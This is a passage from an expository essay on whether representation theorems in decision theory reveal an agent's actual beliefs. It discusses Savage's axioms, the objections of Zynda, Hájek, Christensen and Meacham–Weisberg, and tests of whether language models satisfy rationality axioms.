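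√(2p(1 − p)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes likens this to randomised algorithms, which can often solve a problem with less understanding than a deterministic method requires.

The same bound holds if the agent can't see the whole state, and even if all states look identical to it, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. By moving at random, the robot will eventually press "restart" in front of the stalled machine as many times as the goal requires, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. Its only real decision is the first move, for which it must know whether more than k restarts are likely to work.

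The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, because an agent to which all states look the same could then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The extension is therefore correct, but it shows that the theorem requires little of an agent beyond the probability that the observer wants to find.

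Third, Cifuentes proves that the either-or goals need only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the experiment. In the original proof, a goal with 50 attempts lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, which is more than a quadrillion. With only two alternatives, the error for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2 falls in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

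### Do language models satisfy the axioms?

Richens and colleagues claim as a further advantage that their theorem doesn't need rationality axioms like Savage's, which they say most current AI systems violate. As evidence they cite *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning for language models. But their agents also violated the theorem's condition by failing some goals entirely, so neither set of assumptions fits real systems exactly.

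Raman and colleagues tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions covering 49 skills. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 64 per cent correctly, while Llama-2 7b answered 9 per cent correctly. But many of the questions concern arithmetic, game theory, voting or auctions, which have little to do with Savage's postulates. The skill called "independence" is the ability to keep preferring A to B when a third option appears, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The answer key also assumes that utility is proportional to money, so someone who dislikes risk could satisfy every axiom and still lose marks.

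The most relevant results concern the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure prize that leads people to make Allais's choices. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.08 at avoiding this effect, where 0 is random guessing. The score rose to 0.51 when Raman and colleagues asked the model to explain its reasoning. These results support the claim about models of that generation, but also show that the violations depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the model.

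Later models reason at length before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning switched on, and without it they often failed even basic requirements. Some of the tests included an explicit aim, which in the independence test was to maximise money. A model that follows this instruction correctly will satisfy independence whatever it would otherwise have preferred.

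Tak and colleagues then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. They had it choose between sure sums and gambles with stated odds, and it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Its estimated utility was nearly proportional to money, and it weighted payoffs by almost exactly the stated probabilities. An agent that always chose the higher average payoff would satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for gambles over money.

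The model's choices changed when the odds were unknown, and it nearly always chose a known 50 per cent chance over a mixture of unknown proportions. This is the pattern in Ellsberg's two-urn example, and it violates Savage's postulates if the model makes the same choice whichever colour wins. So a reasoning model may come close to maximising expected utility when it is given the probabilities but depart from it when it has to form its own, which is the case that matters for inferring beliefs.

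The model's preferences also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled, but its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly. An observer could therefore recover one utility function from its choices under the neutral prompt and a very different one from its choices under the fear prompt, and would have to decide which, if either, was the agent's.

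Language models also often answer the same question differently when asked again, so transitivity needs a probabilistic version. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes seven moral principles and estimates, for each of the 21 pairs, how often a model judges a violation of one to be worse than a violation of the other. A model passes if there is a ranking of the seven principles that its judgements match, for every pair, with at least a given probability. If that probability is only one half, an agent that answers by tossing a fair coin fits every ranking and passes, so a convincing test needs a higher threshold. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) works directly with the probabilities a model gives to each answer. One of its conditions is that two labels for the same option must be equally likely, which nothing in the design of a language model guarantees.

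*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of a stable ranking. The researchers asked seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome from some of the choices and used these utilities to predict the rest, with 94 per cent accuracy on average and 89 per cent in the worst case. The models also passed checks for transitivity.

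These choices are between outcomes, not between acts whose outcomes depend on an uncertain event. They therefore test P1, which requires a complete and transitive ranking, but not the sure-thing principle or P4, which Savage needed to derive probabilities. An observer could learn from them which outcomes a model ranks higher, but not what probabilities it assigns to events. Even the ranking may not carry over to other behaviour, since the same study found a gap between the utilities that models express in such choices and what motivates them elsewhere.

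## Does a representation show what the agent believes?

Suppose an observer finds an agent whose preferences obey all of Savage's postulates, and suppose he somehow knows that each outcome has the same utility for her in every state, so the rescaling argument doesn't apply. He might then reason as follows:

1. The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. By the theorem, there are a probability p and a utility function u whose expected utilities order the options exactly as she does, and no other probability does this.
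3. If such a p and u exist, they are the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities.
4. Therefore the agent believes to degree p and desires to degree u.

Her choices support the first premise, and Savage proved the second. But his theorem shows only that a formula fits her ranking. It does not establish the third premise, that the formula also describes her mind. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls this premise Representation Accuracy.

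Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility and wants to keep Irene Adler safe, until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires without changing his preferences. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger her, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that protects her. An observer who applied a representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but these would no longer describe what he believes and wants.

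Someone might object that nobody could have beliefs and desires that don't influence their preferences, because such states wouldn't be beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an extra assumption about how belief and preference are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### Measuring beliefs and justifying them

So far the argument is descriptive, since its conclusion is about what one agent believes. Philosophers also use it to defend probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. They change the first premise to "a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms" and conclude that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey these laws. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* says that some of the confusion about Ramsey's work arose because decision theorists failed to separate measuring beliefs from justifying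 claims about rational beliefs.

The normative argument also needs premise 3. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones would maximise his expected utility by drinking the glass of single malt in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences match those of a possible puritan who maximises expected utility, so they can satisfy every axiom. Without premise 3, the argument gives no reason to call Jones irrational.

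If a defender concludes only that rational people act as if they had probabilistic beliefs, this requires nothing of them beyond the first premise, that their preferences satisfy the axioms.

The normative argument also needs a stronger version of premise 3. An observer who wants to measure beliefs could settle for a reliable regularity in human psychology, but Christensen argues that such a regularity can't justify probabilism, however well confirmed. Psychologists might discover that only people with paranoid delusions have preferences consistent enough to satisfy the axioms, and this wouldn't make the delusions rational.

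### Zynda's belief function

Under premise 2, no other probability fits the agent's preferences. But a function that isn't a probability might fit them, if the agent combines it with her utilities by some rule other than expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, gave an example. Take the probability p and define a new belief function

c(E) = 9 · p(E) + 1.

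An impossible event now has the value 1 and a certain event has the value 10. The function c breaks the addition rule, because c(E or F) = c(E) + c(F) − 1 when E and F don't overlap.

Suppose again that the walker's probability of rain is 0.6 and that her utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and dry, and 10 for free and dry. Her new degrees of belief are 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. She can't simply multiply these by her utilities and add up the results, because the answer would depend on how finely she divides the states. Taking the umbrella gives her a utility of 5 in any weather, which would be worth 10 · 5 = 50 if she treated all weather as one event, and 6.4 · 5 + 4.6 · 5 = 55 if she treated rain and dry weather separately. The new rule therefore subtracts the utility once for each event:

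value(A) = Σ (c(E) · u(A, E) − u(A, E)),

where u(A, E) is the utility of the outcome that act A gives on event E. Taking the umbrella is worth (32 − 5) + (23 − 5) = 45, however she divides the states. Leaving it is worth 0 + (46 − 10) = 36. These are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4, and the same is true of every other act, so both rules rank all acts in the same order.

Alan Hájek, in *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008), used this to object to the normative argument. If the existence of p shows that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability, the existence of c shows equally well that rational beliefs violate those laws. Accepting only the first conclusion requires a reason to prefer p, which the theorem doesn't provide.

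### Different beliefs or different units

Hájek considered the reply that c and p describe the same beliefs in different units, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. He answered that probabilism is about functions that obey the standard axioms of probability, and c does not obey them.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent working paper, argues that this answer is puzzling unless Hájek assumes that only one set of numbers can correctly describe a person's beliefs. The paper also points out that beliefs are psychological states and that a function only describes them, so one state might have several accurate descriptions, some of which are probabilities and some of which are not.

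The table applies five belief functions to the walker. Each has its own rule for calculating the value of an act.

| Belief function | Rain | Dry weather | Value of taking | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10p | 6 | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| 9p + 1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 |
| 10 to the power p | 3.98 | 2.51 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| √p, with a risk function | 0.77 | 0.63 | 5 | 4 |

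In the fourth row, the agent raises each degree of belief to the power of the utility and multiplies the results. In the last row, the agent first applies a risk function that squares each degree of belief, which turns it back into p, and then uses Schmeidler's rule for non-additive degrees of belief. All five agents always make the same choices.

The paper argues that the first four rows describe the same psychological state, and compares them to different ways of measuring length. Suppose a carpenter labels a one-metre plank 10, a two-metre plank 100, and a three-metre plank 1,000. If he lays a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank end to end, he multiplies their labels to get the label for the whole. The planks haven't changed, but he must rewrite any physical law that mentions length. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is normally its stiffness times the distance stretched.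 If he relabels forces the same way, the force becomes the distance raised to the power of the stiffness.

On this account, which the paper calls structural realism, two representations describe the same state if they meet two conditions. Each new number must be a fixed relabelling of an old one, and belief and utility must remain separate factors, so that any belief function can still go with any utility function. The first four rows meet both conditions. Rescaled utilities fail the first, because the same old utility becomes one number in rain and another in dry weather. The last row has an additional factor, the agent's attitude to risk. On the usual reading, she believes in rain to degree 0.77 and in dry weather to degree 0.63, and her attitude to risk exactly cancels the excess, so her psychology differs from the first agent's, although no choice would reveal the difference. One can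 also read √p and the risk function together as a detailed account of how the first agent's belief is made up, but then 0.77 is only one component of that belief.

If this is right, Zynda's example is weaker than it looks, since someone with the belief function 9p + 1 has ordinary probabilistic beliefs on an unusual scale. But the last row is a real counterexample to premise 3. It requires an unlikely coincidence between the agent's beliefs and her attitude to risk, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

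Zynda instead proposed treating as real only what all the rival representations share, which he thought was their ordering of events from least to most likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that an ordering can't represent one person as more confident of something than another person is, or a single person as thinking one event *much* more likely than another. Such differences help explain people's choices. Nobody hesitates over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between bets on Bush and on Dick Cheney being an alien takes a little thought, because the two seem closer in likelihood.

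The working paper adds that a feature can be real even if rival representations don't share it. The carpenter's labels aren't additive, but addition on the metre scale still corresponds to something about planks. Zynda's proposal also seems unstable. If representations with state-dependent utilities count as rivals, they don't all share even the ordering of events by likelihood, because rescaling can reverse which of two events is more likely.

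### Discovery or definition

Meacham and Weisberg offer a more general argument against premise 3. The premise must be either an empirical claim or a definition, and they argue that it fails as either.

As an empirical claim about actual people, the view that a representation shows what an agent believes has limited application, because people often violate the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg add some everyday examples. Some people drive three miles further to save ten cents a gallon on petrol and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The claim that these people maximise expected utility becomes trivial if we defend it by counting every bias, habit and impulse as part of utility, including great satisfaction from a bargain. Utility is then whatever remains of preference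 after we subtract belief.

A defender of the theorem could instead say that expected utility describes people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories of the same kind describe them better, including prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain choices like Allais's. The defender would also give up the exact account of belief that made the theorem attractive.

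One could also retreat to the claim that people *would* have the beliefs in the representation if their preferences satisfied all the axioms. There is no evidence against this, but Meacham and Weisberg think there is none for it either, because nobody has met such a person. They compare it to the claim that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires. One can imagine perfect utilitarians with and without bodily desires, and psychology has little to contribute on the subject.

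This last objection is strongest for a ranking of every possible act. For a limited range of choices, an observer can sometimes check the representation against other information. With Tak and colleagues' small reasoning model, for example, the probabilities that fitted its choices almost exactly matched the odds in the prompt, which is modest evidence that the representation tracked information the model was using. No such check was available for the gambles with unknown odds, where it would have been most useful.

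If premise 3 is instead a definition, it can't be false, because "degree of belief" just means the number the theorem assigns. But then most people have no degrees of belief, because they violate the axioms. The definition also makes the normative theory pointless, since anyone with degrees of belief in this sense automatically maximises expected utility and doesn't need to be told that she should.

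### What else beliefs do

Christensen's main objection is that beliefs do much more than produce preferences. A character in a film grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is walking around his house. An athlete performs badly because she has little confidence that she will succeed. Patients who are confident that they are taking effective medicine often get better even if the pills contain no active ingredient, and their preferences don't explain their recovery.

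Ramsey said he was interested in belief only as a basis of action. Christensen replies that people don't have one state of opinion for choosing and another for being afraid. A man who is more willing to bet that there is an intruder is also more frightened and more inclined to say so. The obvious explanation is that a single degree of belief causes all three. If we define the belief as his disposition to bet, the correlation between betting and fear becomes mysterious.

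These connections can also suggest different beliefs. One set of beliefs might fit the man's bets perfectly, while another fits them less well but also fits his fears, his inferences and what he says. Christensen sees no guarantee that the first set is the better interpretation, even when the man's preferences satisfy every axiom.

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Hájek describe someone with beliefs but no preferences. A Zen monk looks at a mountain and is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but he has freed himself of desire and is indifferent between all things. If someone offers him a bet on which mountain it is, he doesn't care whether he takes it, whatever the odds. Christensen makes a similar point by imagining a person who comes to care less and less about more and more things. Even if she ended up with no preferences, it doesn't seem that she would have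 lost her beliefs as a result.

One reply is that the monk would start to prefer favourable bets if he acquired desires, and that his beliefs consist in this disposition. Christensen answers that such a being might be unable to acquire desires, or might lose its picture of the world while acquiring them.

The monk is a counterexample to the idea that having a belief *is* having a certain pattern of preferences. That idea is the main reason anyone has given for accepting premise 3 as more than a generalisation about people. Premise 3 itself survives the example, because the monk's complete indifference violates P5, and so no unique probability fits his preferences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept, understood through its place in our theories rather than defined in terms of something else.

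### Belief as the best explanation of choice

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that the critics misunderstand what a belief is. We attribute beliefs and desires to people because together they explain what people do. When a man sells his shares, for example, we might say he has become more confident that the price will fall. Ramsey proposed taking it as a law of psychology that people act on the mathematical expectation, and defining degree of belief by its place in that law. The philosopher Patrick Maher later held that an attribution of probabilities and utilities is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good sense of a person's preferences, and better sense than any competing one. An interpretation under which all the person's preferences maximise expected utility makes perfect sense of them.

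On this view, the observer has nothing further to discover. Holmes couldn't have acquired all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires while his own preferences stayed the same, because their effect on his preferences is what makes them his beliefs and desires. The view also doesn't depend on stipulating a new meaning for "belief". Christensen rejects the view, but says its most charitable version is a scientific definition, which combines our ordinary concept with psychologists' findings.

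David Lewis gave a broader account of interpretation in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. According to Lewis, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis also required charity, meaning we should attribute to Karl the beliefs that someone with his history and evidence ought to have, apart from errors we can explain.

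Charity helps identify an agent's beliefs when her choices alone don't settle them. The walker's bets fitted a probability of rain of 0.5 if money was worth the same to her in any weather, and 0.25 if it was worth three times as much in the rain. If she has just read a reliable forecast that gives rain an even chance, 0.5 is the more charitable interpretation. Lewis's account also includes much of what Christensen criticises decision theorists for leaving out, because Karl's fear and his recovery after taking a sugar pill are among the physical facts about him.

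This seems the best version of the reply, but giving it comes close to conceding the point. Lewis's interpreter accepts the beliefs in a representation only if they also fit Karl's evidence and everything else about him. An agent's preferences could satisfy the axioms while different beliefs best fit the rest of the facts, and premise 3 would then be false.

### Simplicity and measurement

A second reply is that the simplest representation is the most likely to be true, even though others exist. Expected utility needs no subtraction for each event and no risk function that happens to undo the agent's beliefs. Scientists accept simple theories over complicated ones that make the same predictions, and it would be odd to demand more from psychology.

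Simplicity gives an observer a reason to prefer the first row of the table to the last, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if an agent's attitude to risk always cancelled the distortion in her beliefs. It doesn't help with the other three rows, where choosing p is like choosing metres over inches if the structural realist is right. Simplicity also can't settle every case in which the difference is real. If someone's bets in dollars and in yen imply different beliefs, the representations in the two currencies are equally simple.

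A simple summary of an agent's choices also doesn't show that a simple mechanism produced them. People use rules of thumb and shortcuts, and there is no reason to think natural selection favored the formula that is shortest on paper. Nor does a representation's convenience show that it is true. Zynda was willing to choose the probabilistic representation on practical grounds, but he thought this required a less than fully realistic view of beliefs.

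The third reply is that the theorem is meant to show how to measure beliefs, not to prove that people have them. We already know that people have beliefs from what they say, how they reason and what they feel. The theorem measures those beliefs as a thermometer measures a temperature that exists whether or not anyone measures it. On this view, premise 3 is an ordinary assumption about an instrument. It can be true of some agents and false of others, and an observer can look for evidence of which. Christensen accepts that preferences might be a reliable guide to beliefs without defining them.

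This reply is the most convincing of the three, and it accounts for both the monk and Holmes. The monk has beliefs, but betting doesn't measure them. The blow to the head broke the connection between Holmes's beliefs and his preferences, so inferring his beliefs from his preferences gives the wrong result. But anyone who accepts this reply must give up on explaining belief in terms of something more observable. To know whether the method works for a particular agent, an observer needs evidence of her beliefs that doesn't come from the theorem.

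### The economists' dispute

Many economists would say that they don't need to defend premise 3. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that economic models are about choices and have no implications for what goes on in the brain. On this view, to say that someone maximises a utility function is to describe her choices compactly. If a psychologist found that people who buy insurance never think about probabilities, that wouldn't count against an expected utility model that correctly predicted how much insurance they buy. Economists may get ideas for new models from psychology, but they can test those models only against choices.

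Bjorndahl and Halpern mention a similar answer to people who doubt that anyone has Savage's mathematical apparatus in their head. A theorist can reply that he is trying to represent the agent's decision-making, not duplicate it.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List reject this position in "Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics" (2016). They argue that it confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Physicists learn about electrons from instrument readings, but they don't treat "electron" as shorthand for a pattern of readings. Similarly, economists could rely entirely on choices as evidence and still treat beliefs and desires as real states that produce those choices. If the best theory of choice refers to such states, we have the same kind of reason to believe in them as in other things that scientists can't observe directly. Dietrich and List also see no reason to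 rule out evidence other than choices in advance.

Gul and Pesendorfer's position is consistent, and it avoids the gap in the argument because they don't conclude that a representation shows what the agent believes. But an economist who accepts it can't say that people buy insurance because they overestimate the risk of fire, unless "overestimate" is also just a description of what they buy. Dekel and Lipman (2010), two economists who work on these theorems, say that the aims of economic theory are prediction and understanding. A summary of past choices can be enough for prediction as long as circumstances stay the same. When circumstances change, it matters what produced the choices. For example, an economist who wants to know whether an information campaign will reduce the demand for insurance needs to know whether people buy it because of their beliefs.

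### Defending probabilism without premise 3

Christensen thinks the normative argument can replace premise 3 with a requirement of rationality, which Meacham and Weisberg call Informed Preference. If an agent is more confident of B than of A, she ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. On this view, Holmes does have Moriarty's beliefs after the blow, but he is irrational because his preferences don't match them. Christensen argues that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and match her beliefs, so her beliefs must be probabilities.

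Meacham and Weisberg answer that the last step doesn't follow. Informed Preference concerns only which of two propositions the agent is more confident of, so any function that puts propositions in the same order as p will satisfy it. One of their examples is

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, with f(1) infinite.

If the walker's probability of rain is 0.6, this function gives rain the value 0.5, dry weather about −0.33, and an impossible event −1. The function breaks every law of probability, but it ranks all events in the same order as her probabilities do, so she would still rather bet on rain than on dry weather.

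The objection holds even if f is only another relabelling of p, as a structural realist could reply. The agent in the last row of the table also satisfies Informed Preference, and on the usual reading her beliefs differ from p.

Christensen's argument does support the weaker conclusion that a rational agent's beliefs obey de Finetti's rules for comparing how likely events are. One rule, familiar from Savage's ranking of events, is that if two events are each combined with a third that is incompatible with both, the more likely one stays more likely. Meacham and Weisberg find this result unexciting because the rules are more plausible than the preference axioms the argument derives them from.

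In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) works in the opposite direction, starting from probabilities and utilities and asking what an agent who has them should prefer. This approach needs a reason for having probabilistic beliefs that doesn't depend on preference. Easwaran uses James Joyce's 1998 argument that beliefs that obey the laws of probability are, in a certain sense, closer to the truth.

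The most basic requirement on preference in this theory is dominance: an agent should prefer one act to another if the first has a better outcome in every state. Dominance alone doesn't tell the walker what to do, since leaving the umbrella is better if it stays dry and worse if it rains. Further principles specify when she should be indifferent between two acts. For example, one might require her to be indifferent to moving some utility from one state to another that is equally likely. If it rains in six of ten equally likely states, leaving the umbrella gives her a utility of 0 in those six and 10 in the other four. By this principle, leaving it is as good as an act with a utility of 4 in every state. Taking it gives her 5 in every state, so she should take it.

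This argument gives her a reason to maximise expected utility, and it doesn't use premise 3. But it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what she believes, because it takes her probabilities and utilities as given. It therefore can't show whether people have precise probabilities and utilities, or what they are.

### Evidence that could close the gap

The evidence an observer should look for depends on which of these positions he accepts. Someone who agrees with Maher needs no more evidence once he has an agent's whole ranking. Gul and Pesendorfer would accept only more choices as further evidence. Choices in new settings can be more informative than they might expect, because two representations that agree in one setting may predict different choices in another.

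The walker in the earlier example is indifferent between a £10 bet on rain and a £10 bet on dry weather. An observer could test whether her probability of rain is 0.5 or 0.25 by promising her free taxis on wet days. If it is 0.5, each bet is still worth 5 to her. If it is 0.25 and she wanted the money for a taxi, money is no longer worth more to her in the rain, so the bet on rain falls to 0.25 · 10 = 2.5 while the bet on dry weather stays at 7.5, and she now prefers the bet on dry weather. The observer has to assume that his promise changes what she wants but not what she believes. That is plausible, but the assumption comes from ordinary psychology, not from the theorem.

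No choice can distinguish an agent with belief function p from one with √p and a risk function that cancels the square root, but an observer could ask the agent what she believes. If she calls rain 77 per cent likely and dry weather 63 per cent likely, that is some evidence that her beliefs don't sum to 100 per cent, though it may only show that she is bad at expressing them as percentages. Reports are more useful when the differences are large. If Holmes tells Watson that he is sure the plan will endanger Adler and that he hopes it does, we have a good reason to doubt the representation. For the monk, almost the only evidence is what he reports and what he infers. If he learns that Everest lies behind him and concludes that he is looking at another mountain, he has beliefs, whether or not he would bet on them.

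Structural realism implies that the agent has separate states corresponding to p and u, and that these independently cause her preferences. New evidence about the weather should therefore change every choice that depends on rain without changing how much she minds getting wet. Buying a better coat should change how much she minds getting wet without changing how likely she thinks rain is. If changing either state also changed the other, p and u would describe her mind poorly, even if they always fitted her choices.

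Looking inside an agent doesn't avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy, and they compare their method with research that tries to read such a model from a neural network's internal activity. In both cases, researchers treat being able to recover the model as evidence that the system has learned it. But a network could contain information that it doesn't use, just as Holmes has beliefs that don't guide his preferences. A better test is to alter the internal state and see whether the system's predictions and choices change as they would if it believed something else.

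This evidence wouldn't be enough for the normative argument. Even if everyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms had probabilistic beliefs, it wouldn't follow that people ought to have them. That conclusion requires a principle about how a rational person's beliefs should relate to her preferences or to the truth.
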